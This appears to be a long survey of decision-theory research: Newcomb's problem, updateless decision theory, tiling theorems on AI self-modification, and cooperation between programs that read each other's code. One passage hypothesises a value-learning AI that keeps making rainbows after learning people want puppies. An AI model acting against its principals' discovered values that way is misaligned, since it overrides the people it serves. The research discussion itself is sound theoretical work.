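In one version of Newcomb's problem, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where you come from. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so on the natural reading FDT treats the link between your choice and her prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking two boxes. Yet the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction. Demski was sympathetic to this objection, but wasn't sure that anyone should take one box against such a crude predictor. He also suggested that the link might be partly logical. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children, and you are one of them, then supposing that you chose differently might mean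 supposing that the others did too.

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical object computes. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or using the minus sign to mean "positive". If there is no fact about which it is doing, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running your decision function. Demski answered that we need such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, but agreed that FDT still lacks an account of them.

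By July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* described the debate as an impasse. Neither side can refute the other while FDT's central term is undefined, so an answer is more likely to come from models that define all their terms.

### One sum behind the exact models

Several researchers have put Newcomb's problem into models of that kind. Let q₁ be the probability that the million is in the box supposing you take one box, and q₂ the probability supposing you take both. The expected payoff is q₁ × $1,000,000 for taking one box and q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected payoff exactly when q₁ − q₂ is more than 0.001. The researchers' verdicts conflict because their models give different values for q₁ − q₂.

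*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the agent inside an environment with a hidden state, which in Newcomb's problem includes the contents of the opaque box. An EDT agent updates her beliefs about the hidden state on the act she is considering, so with a predictor of accuracy p, her probability that the opaque box is full is 2p − 1 higher if she takes only that box than if she takes both. A CDT agent doesn't update on the act, so her probability is the same either way and she takes both boxes.

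"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) finds two natural versions of EDT for an agent who makes a series of choices, but only one of CDT. EDT has two because the agent can update either on her next action or on her whole policy. The paper's model must give every action some probability, since an agent can't condition on an act she is certain not to take. This assumption rules out the kind of self-knowledge that causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

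### Can an agent learn to take one box?

Vanessa Kosoy objects to giving the agent a finished model of the world. In a comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that a type of world model is meaningful only when paired with a method for learning models of that type. She said that if Newcomb's problem repeats, any reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards by trial and error) will learn to take one box, because that brings the money. It will end up believing that taking one box causes the million to appear.

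A 2021 theorem by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse seems to support the opposite conclusion. It concerns learners that estimate the reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. According to the summary in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), such learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, and may never reach the best one. A policy is ratifiable if its actions are the best available to an agent who has that policy.

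In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take one box but can't foresee the random draw that decides each round. Within any round, the contents of the box are then independent of the agent's action, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. The gap is zero, and one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Kosoy's learner does better when the predictions track its actual choices. She said that a learner would converge on taking one box against a predictor that learns from its past choices, and on taking both against a predictor that only analyses its source code.

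In the first of those cases, the learner has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since doing so fills later boxes. Demski asked what happens if the rounds are so far apart that the agent hardly cares about the next one. Kosoy answered that such an agent should take both boxes. Demski thought it would still have reason to wish it were a predictable one-boxer. Repetition makes the problem learnable but also changes it, because Nozick's chooser plays only once.

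Kosoy and her collaborators later developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some questions open. The agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result, taking the worst case over whatever a hypothesis leaves open. In her comment, Kosoy applied an early form of this idea to a repeated version of the blackmail case that defeats EDT. With the figures from the stock-trading example, the scandal has a 0.4 percent chance under one hypothesis, whatever the agent does. An agent who accepts this hypothesis can limit her average loss to $0.6 million by refusing to pay. Under a rival hypothesis, paying prevents the scandal, but the best guaranteed result is a $150 million loss because the message offering the deal might never arrive. The first guarantee is better, so the agent learns to refuse.

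Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy α reads that policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Moving p from 0 to 1 raises the expected contents of the opaque box by $10 × (2α − 1) and gives up $1, so one-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that threshold, as an EDT agent would with the same prizes.

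The result does not answer Kosoy's objection, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and, as they say, it had nothing to learn. The agent takes one box because it compares whole policies and, in its model, the prediction varies with the policy.

The agent did learn in a different experiment, where the gamble with the higher usual reward might carry a rare catastrophic loss. In mostly dangerous worlds its catastrophe rate was 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for an ordinary Bayesian agent that began almost sure the world was safe. A Bayesian agent with accurate initial beliefs did equally well, and in mostly safe worlds the first agent earned much less reward because of its caution. The experiment is some evidence for planning around the worst case, but it doesn't help settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

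### What the predictor looks at

Sjölander (2026) asks in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* which decision theory a policy-maker should teach everyone. He proposes personal decision theory, under which you maximise what you expect an act to do for you in particular, rather than its average effect in the population. He proves that this theory does best if people's beliefs are accurate and their decision theory affects them only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because your decision theory may also affect the prediction.

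Personal decision theory and CDT both recommend taking two boxes in his model, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Whether CDT or EDT earns a person more depends on how much making them follow CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With the usual prizes, EDT earns more if the increase is above 0.001, the same threshold as before. The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the size of this increase. A predictor who relies on age and sex might have an excellent record, but teaching someone a new decision theory changes neither, so the increase would be zero and CDT would earn more.

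Neal reaches a similar division by asking how anyone could build the predictor. A realistic one would sort people into categories and predict that you will do what most people in your category have done. Its predictions could easily be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, and Neal thinks you should clearly take both boxes in that case. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious and can't tell that she is simulated, CDT recommends taking one box, for the reason that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also explored. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, you may do best to choose at random.

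Neal's case for two-boxing against the realistic predictor is an appeal to intuition, though a well-prepared one. A committed EDT agent who has no special information about herself can follow every step of the description and still take one box. But his distinction between predictors who simulate you and those who know only your category narrows the dispute. In the first case, EDT, FDT and a CDT agent unsure whether she is the simulation can all favour one box. In the second, CDT recommends both boxes and FDT probably does too, leaving only EDT to recommend one.

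One-boxing is therefore confirmed only if we assume that supposing a different choice also means supposing a different prediction, with the probability of that prediction changing by more than one in a thousand. Whether an exact model favours one box or two depends on whether it includes this assumption, and none of the models derives it from something both sides accept. The assumption is easiest to defend for a program whose code the predictor can run, which is the case that worried MIRI. FDT was supposed to specify when the assumption holds in general, but that part of the theory remains unformalised.

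## Has updateless choice been shown to do what was claimed for it?

Supporters of UDT claimed that it does more than give good advice about Newcomb's problem. One of their main examples was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, a predictor who is never wrong, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. You know these rules, and the coin has landed heads.

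Paying now costs $10 and gains you nothing, so under CDT and EDT you refuse. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, while refusing was worth $0. Under both theories, you would therefore have accepted a chance to bind yourself to pay. Under UDT, you pay even if you never bound yourself, because you do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do.

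From 2009 on, supporters generalized from cases like this one, claiming that an agent that always acts as it would have committed to acting should never need commitments or want to rewrite itself. LessWrong's entry on UDT warns that AI systems without this consistency have an incentive to modify themselves, which it calls "inherently risky". Deterrence is a practical example. If retaliating would leave it worse off, a CDT or EDT agent will see no reason to retaliate after an attack, so its threats deter nobody who understands it. A UDT agent will retaliate if the threat was worth making in advance.

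Philosophers had been debating a similar problem. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster if they cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had defended the theory by blaming the agents' inability to bind themselves, a defence Meacham suggested rejecting. To counter the claim that every decision rule leads such agents to disaster, Meacham set out a "cohesive" decision theory, which Dai accepts is equivalent to an updateless form of EDT or CDT.

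An agent can stick to all its plans and still want to change its decision theory. A "sophisticated" chooser, in the philosophers' sense, plans around what she expects her later self to do. She knows she will refuse to pay Omega on heads, so she never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. But if she could rewrite herself before the coin flip, she would become someone who pays. UDT's proponents claimed that an agent following it would not want to rewrite itself in this way, a property called tiling.

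### One response or a whole policy

Dai's two versions of UDT differ in what the agent chooses. In the notation of Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, p is the agent's prior, u is utility, o is an observation and π* is the agent's own policy:

- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a that maximises E_p(u | π*(o) = a)
- UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π that maximises E_p(u | π* = π)

Both rules use the prior p even after the agent has seen o.

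A case with two buttons shows how the bug in UDT 1.0 arises. You ask an agent to press a green or a red button, then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks that, whatever it does now, it presses red on the other turn with probability r. Red is then worth $5 × r and green $10 × (1 − r), so UDT 1.0 recommends red whenever r is above two thirds. An agent whose prior makes red that likely can therefore end up with $5 instead of $10. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares whole policies and presses green twice.

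The problem arises only if the agent is told which turn it is on. If the two turns looked identical, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would also recommend green.

### When an agent leaves itself alone

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published a tiling theorem for UDT in March 2025, the first as far as they knew. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove, for which Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive result.

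Their first theorem relies on the idea of an effective policy. For example, a robot's original policy might sometimes have it alter its own circuits with a soldering iron. The effective policy has the robot convincingly pretend to solder instead, then respond as the alteration would have forced it to. It replaces every self-modification in this way, so none remains, and from the outside the robot behaves exactly as it would under the original policy.

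The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment may punish agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for running on a particular processor or being written in C++. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves.

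To prove this, let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

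An early commenter on LessWrong complained that UDT achieves this kind of consistency "pretty much by definition", and the proof largely supports this. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. Nobody could build a powerful agent that way, because real agents must think afresh in new situations and can't know in advance what their later, better-informed selves will conclude. The theorem also leaves the agent indifferent between each self-modifying policy and its harmless equivalent. The agent has no incentive to modify itself, but the proof doesn't rule this out when the two policies tie for best.

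### Trusting a choice you can't foresee

UDT 1.0 is closer to how a real agent would work, because the agent considers one response at a time and can be unsure about the others. But it needs stronger assumptions, since an agent in the button case would have good reason to rewrite itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

Demski and colleagues first prove a theorem that directly rules out such cases. It assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. They reject this as an explanation of trust because it amounts to assuming that the agent already thinks its decisions are good.

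Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own method of choosing. It limits self-modification severely. A modifying action can change only one response, which must be to a different observation, and it can't force any further modification. Suppose the agent is considering such an action, m, which would force it to do b on another occasion. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Under an assumption called Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth exactly as much as its harmless look-alike would be if the agent were going to do b anyway.
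2. That can't be more than the value of the best pair of actions, where the first is any non-modifying action now and the second is any response on the other occasion.
3. Under Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least this value if it makes the best choice now and knows only that its other response will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is.
4. Under Action Coordination, the agent is certain that the response from the best pair is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
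5. Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, and so will choose the response that looks best when considered alone. It already expects what step 3 supposed, so m is worth no more than the best non-modifying action.

The agent never has to know what it will do on the other occasion, which is a real advance on the first theorem. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all their theorems as preliminary sketches.

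Fine-Grained Fairness is at least as questionable for an AI that designs a successor. In a 2024 discussion, a commenter gave Demski a counterexample to tiling in which an early decision and a late one are evidence about different things. If people decide to program an AI to take some action, their choice is mostly evidence about what other people and other evolved species would do. If a superintelligence makes the same choice a thousand years later, its choice is mostly evidence about other superintelligences. An updateless agent that uses EDT may then want to prevent its successor from making the later decision for itself. Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that one could assume the two decisions have the same correlations. Fine-Grained Fairness makes that assumption. The commenter thought it was a big assumption that shouldn't be relied on in practice.

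A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the requirement of perfect foresight. It first shows that if the agent's estimate in step 3 is too low by some amount ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in the remaining steps. It then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the rewards, and proves that the average advantage of self-modification tends to zero, though the agent may still want to rewrite itself in some rounds.

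The stronger theorem still limits each modification to a single response, and it needs one of three further conditions: the agent's choice on one observation is independent of its choice on another, the guarantee covers only a restricted set of situations that need not include the best one, or the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The third condition is awkward for the systems that worried MIRI, because a single bad action by one of them could be catastrophic. The proof also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of estimates, so it doesn't cover a successor that learns for itself.

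By the standards set out earlier, the claim that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves is confirmed under added assumptions. The main assumption is mild for an agent that chooses everything at once, but such an agent is unrealistic. If the agent instead keeps thinking as it acts, the assumptions exclude much of what an AI would do when building another AI.

### Committing to arbitrary beliefs

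All this assumes that the agent has a prior worth following. An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics. Under logical induction, its mathematical beliefs become sensible as it thinks for longer, but the early ones can be almost anything. It is hard to defend acting on the commitments the agent would have made based on those early beliefs.

Demski and colleagues hope that an updateless agent could learn to disregard a bad prior, as it can with ordinary evidence. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows you some practice flips first. In one version of the game, Omega pays on tails if you would have paid after seeing those same practice flips. Under UDT, you then estimate the bias from the flips and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. In another version, your chance of getting the $100 depends on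 how you would have acted across all the practice flips you might have seen. Under UDT, you then ignore the practice flips and pay as if the coin were fair. So an updateless agent uses evidence only when the predictor's reasoning takes it into account.

Nobody has managed to reproduce this for mathematical uncertainty. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation, since an agent that thinks for an hour changes its beliefs without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence describing all those beliefs is far longer than any sentence the agent currently assigns a probability to, so the agent can't weigh the belief states it might end up in. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around this length problem.

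In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski defined a version of UDT by adding conditions to logical induction. The work produced no tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues concede that this version is "not a very good one". They now conjecture that further conditions will be enough. Until someone proves this, the claim about tiling remains unformalised for agents that are updateless about mathematics.

### Soto's trade-off

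Soto came to think the obstacle was fundamental. In 2024 he argued against the view, common among people who worry about conflict between AIs, that superintelligences will avoid such conflict by being updateless.

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, and asks for money if the digit is even. Before you work out the digit, a policy of paying looks profitable. Once you know it is even and act on that, you stop cooperating with the version of you for whom the digit is odd. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations, most of which you can't predict. Soto concluded that for every piece of information, you have to choose between the benefits of learning it and the strategic benefits of not letting your actions depend on it.

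Soto thinks the same problem returns if an agent learns everything first and decides afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, other agents can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless and has gained nothing from learning them.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this picture of updatelessness. He said an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. The exception would be if another agent perversely punished it for having learned something, and the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

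Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said his talk of agents "scared" of information had been a caricature. He argued that they must decide in advance which information may affect which actions, using whatever prior they have at the time. Letting their actions depend on more information helps them respond well to others but can also let others exploit them. No rule gets this right for every prior, and agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate anyway. Soto doubted this, because the task gets harder as the agents get cleverer, just as a Go program that improves has a better chance against a human but not against a copy of itself, which improves too.

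Yudkowsky's reply refutes a caricature of the argument but not the argument itself. Both sides accept that being updateless is the way to get the most expected value under a given prior. They disagree about whether AIs' actual priors will be good enough, and compatible enough, when their policies are settled.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent always benefits from thinking more clearly, but it gives up the gains from the π version of the game. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not accept the same restraint. The commenter was willing to lose some value in exchange for a simpler theory.

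### Letting the prior change

Another response is to let the agent replace its prior without updating it in the usual way. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes such proposals as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence.

The name comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, which is about possibilities that an agent has never thought of. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start. Then, of the policies consistent with what it has already done, it follows the one that is best according to that prior.

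They illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or carry on. Alice faces a predictor that foresees how she will respond and then moves first. If the predictor swerves and she carries on, she loses nothing. If the predictor carries on, she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will carry on regardless, so carrying on regardless is her best policy.

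Then the predictor carries on, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. If she decides that she should have given this a probability of one half, carrying on has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves and loses 1. But a normal predictor can foresee this too, so it carries on to put the idea in her head, and she loses 1 where a stubborn Alice would have lost nothing.

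Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, since a stubborn Alice would crash into the crazy predictors. They leave open whether an open-minded agent would want to rewrite itself to be closed-minded. One possible reason is that others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent may therefore lack the property that made UDT attractive, which is having no reason to rewrite itself.

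Demski defended a broader kind of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega asks you for $100 every week because of a single coin flip. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid you $10,000 a week. Under UDT, you should keep paying forever, because the calculation is the same each week. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though several commenters were happy to keep paying.

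His second example relies less on the reader's sympathy. Suppose your prior gave a 50 percent chance that you would be born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way, but you were born on Earth. Under UDT, you should refuse Omega, because your past self would have cared about the lizards' rewards. Even the standard verdict on counterfactual mugging therefore depends on the prior containing no such worlds. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, and a broad prior will include strange worlds. A commenter objected that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel out Lizard World. Demski admitted he had overstated the case, but thought an exact balance unlikely.

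The problem also affects an AI that is supposed to learn what people value. Suppose it thinks we are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will later find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if we value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if we value puppies. Making whatever we turn out to value is worth 95 on average, against 50 for always making rainbows, so UDT recommends learning. But suppose people who value rainbows also care just as much about rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 half the time, or 100 on average, while learning is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after discovering that we want puppies. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

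He considered requiring an agent to adopt its updated beliefs eventually, after a delay. He also sketched a bargain between the possible worlds in the agent's prior. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega visits five times, asking for $100 each time. If you maximise the product of your final wealth in the two branches, you pay twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500. Demski developed the bargaining idea further in 2025 under the name Geometric UDT. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* leaves open the question of when ordinary UDT is compatible with learning at all.

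### What the theory's developers now think

Demski still thinks people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something. In a 2026 essay, he asked readers to treat decision theories as designs. A designer puts a procedure into a problem and sees how well it does on average. The test is fair only if the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens when it is used. For instance, a CDT agent who knows that CDT agents always smoke can't assume the smoking lesion's statistics apply to her, so the usual comparison with EDT is unfair.

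UDT gives the best procedure for each problem that meets one version of this condition, including counterfactual mugging. This is nearly true by definition, since UDT selects the policy with the highest expected value and Demski judges procedures by expected value. He also acknowledged that UDT doesn't give one procedure that is best for every problem, because someone must supply a prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs. A stricter version of the condition, under which a simulated agent must know that it might be simulated, favours theories that update. Demski now allows that an agent that cares only about the real world could reasonably refuse to pay Omega.

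Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. He now models agents that do update, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

Dai is more doubtful. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that MIRI was wrong to present FDT, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance, and says he is "really not sure" that UDT is on the right track. He lists seven major problems, most of them wide open.

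Two of the problems concern what the agent values. People seem to care especially about themselves and the situation they are in, but UDT doesn't allow for such preferences. It also treats disagreements about how to reason from the fact that you exist as differences in preference, without explaining where those preferences come from. Two more problems are how to define logical counterfactuals and how to be updateless about mathematics when agents may race to commit. Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

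The remaining two concern other agents. Dai finds game theory more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents, and gives a case in which the CDT agents win. A few CDT agents are hidden in a large population of UDT agents, and the agents are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate because most partners reason as they do. The CDT agents defect, and with the payoffs used earlier they usually collect $1,001,000, while the UDT agents usually collect $1,000,000. This counts against UDT if the best theory is the one whose followers end up richest.

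In a later discussion of the list, Dai said he wasn't sure whether he would pay in counterfactual mugging himself, but was more certain that people should build AIs that do. The philosopher he was talking to replied that it might be irrational for a person to pay but still sensible to build a machine that pays, and that neither would determine whether advanced AIs will in fact commit to paying. The tiling theorems bear mainly on the decision to build such a machine, because they describe conditions under which it would have no reason to stop paying.

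## Does cooperation between programs that read each other survive proof?

The idea that agents who reason alike should cooperate is decades older than UDT. In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who each know the other is rational should cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. J. V. Howard later compared such players to two good students who work out the same sum and so must get the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and thought that knowing the other player had similar mental abilities was enough to justify cooperating.

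The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. He compared a player who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses but says he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore considered players modelled as programs that exchange code before the game, but still rejected cooperation as irrational.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, recount this history and then try to turn the intuition into theorems. In a LessWrong post with the same title, co-author Patrick LaVictoire traced the work to ideas about formalising decision theory that had appeared on the forum.

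### Cooperating with an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both players then get 3. If either player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in the 1980s.

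If two programs each cooperate only when the other's code is identical to their own, the proof that they cooperate is very short, but one extra space in either program makes both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example where this matters. Two charitable funds run by AI each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend on their towns, each gets 30,000 units, but if both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. The funds could publish their code and cooperate, but each system probably contains code specific to its own causes, so a test for identical programs would fail.

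### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

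Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so you might expect neither to find one. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A has a proof, B is true.
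2. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove A and to prove B.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The axioms of arithmetic are enough to establish this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, but here it produces the better outcome. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

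FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, since many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and make you much sicker but won't. Cooperating in return would mean infecting your friends, which nobody thinks you should do. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

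Caspar Oesterheld, who works on the same problem, is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he imagined an opponent who sometimes submits CooperateBot and sometimes submits a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If your program meets CooperateBot, it may be inside the other program's simulation, where defecting would make the other program defect against you. Whether to exploit CooperateBot then depends on who you think wrote it.

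No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality that would favour PrudentBot and did not find one.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined cannot run on a computer, because no program can determine in every case whether a sentence has a proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that can run. It checks every proof of up to k characters and cooperates only if one shows that its opponent will cooperate.

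Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these programs cooperate whenever the length limit k is large enough. Roughly, this works because writing down k takes only about log k characters, so a proof that mentions the limit grows far more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it.

The two programs can have different code and different limits on proof length. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it can prove, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The limit is higher for opponents with longer code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once their limits are high enough.

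The theorem doesn't give a usable value of k, and trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that programs could finish almost at once if they tried the right proof first. But the more the programmers rely on such shortcuts, the more they have to agree on beforehand. Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run the match, but left the question open.

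### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and simulate its opponent otherwise.

When two such programs meet with ε = 0.01, each usually starts a chain of simulations within simulations. Every level has a 1 percent chance of stopping, so the chain has 99 simulations on average and is certain to end. The last level cooperates and each level above copies it, so both programs cooperate.

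This program cooperates only 1 percent of the time with a program that always defects. The defector therefore earns 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, against 3 for cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability c earns 1.03 + 1.97c on average, so it does best by always cooperating. A larger ε shortens the chain but makes defection more attractive. A defector earns 1 + 3ε on average, so the equilibrium holds until ε reaches two thirds, where defecting also earns 3.

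Programs that use different methods can still cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, and also with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates occasional unconditional cooperation. The program that looks for an exact copy cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that the newer programs are less fragile, but Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have not formalised robustness. When Oesterheld and his colleagues presented later work, a game theorist found it strange that they had not defined the property they were trying to achieve.

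Cooperation also depends on how programs predict each other. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post, the FairBot result no longer held when MIRI's researchers replaced proofs with probabilistic predictions. One replacement, NicerBot, cooperates slightly more often than it predicts its opponent will. If the margin is 1 percentage point, an opponent that cooperates 99 percent of the time still gets full cooperation and earns 3.01 on average, more than it would by always cooperating. Two NicerBots are therefore not in equilibrium.

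### When the kinder program defects

Critch and colleagues compared FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD seems more cooperative because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

Two CUPODs with large enough limits defect against each other. If the sentence "both programs defect" has a short enough proof, both programs find it and defect, which makes the sentence true. Critch's version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". So two programs can read all of each other's code, reason without error, and still do worse than if both had cooperated.

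More reasoning can also change the result in other games. If CUPOD can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. It finds the proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters.

Experts are poor at predicting these outcomes. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 percent wrongly expected the search to fail and the programs to defect. Critch and colleagues could not determine some outcomes themselves, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, though they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

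"Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs" suggests that institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings should first move from policies like CUPOD (cooperate unless there is proof of defection) to policies like DUPOC (defect unless there is proof of cooperation). Applying this to companies and governments relies on an analogy, since the theorems assume agents that can represent and derive proofs about each other.

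### Too many equilibria

Mutual cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria of the program game. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what he could secure if all the others tried to punish him.

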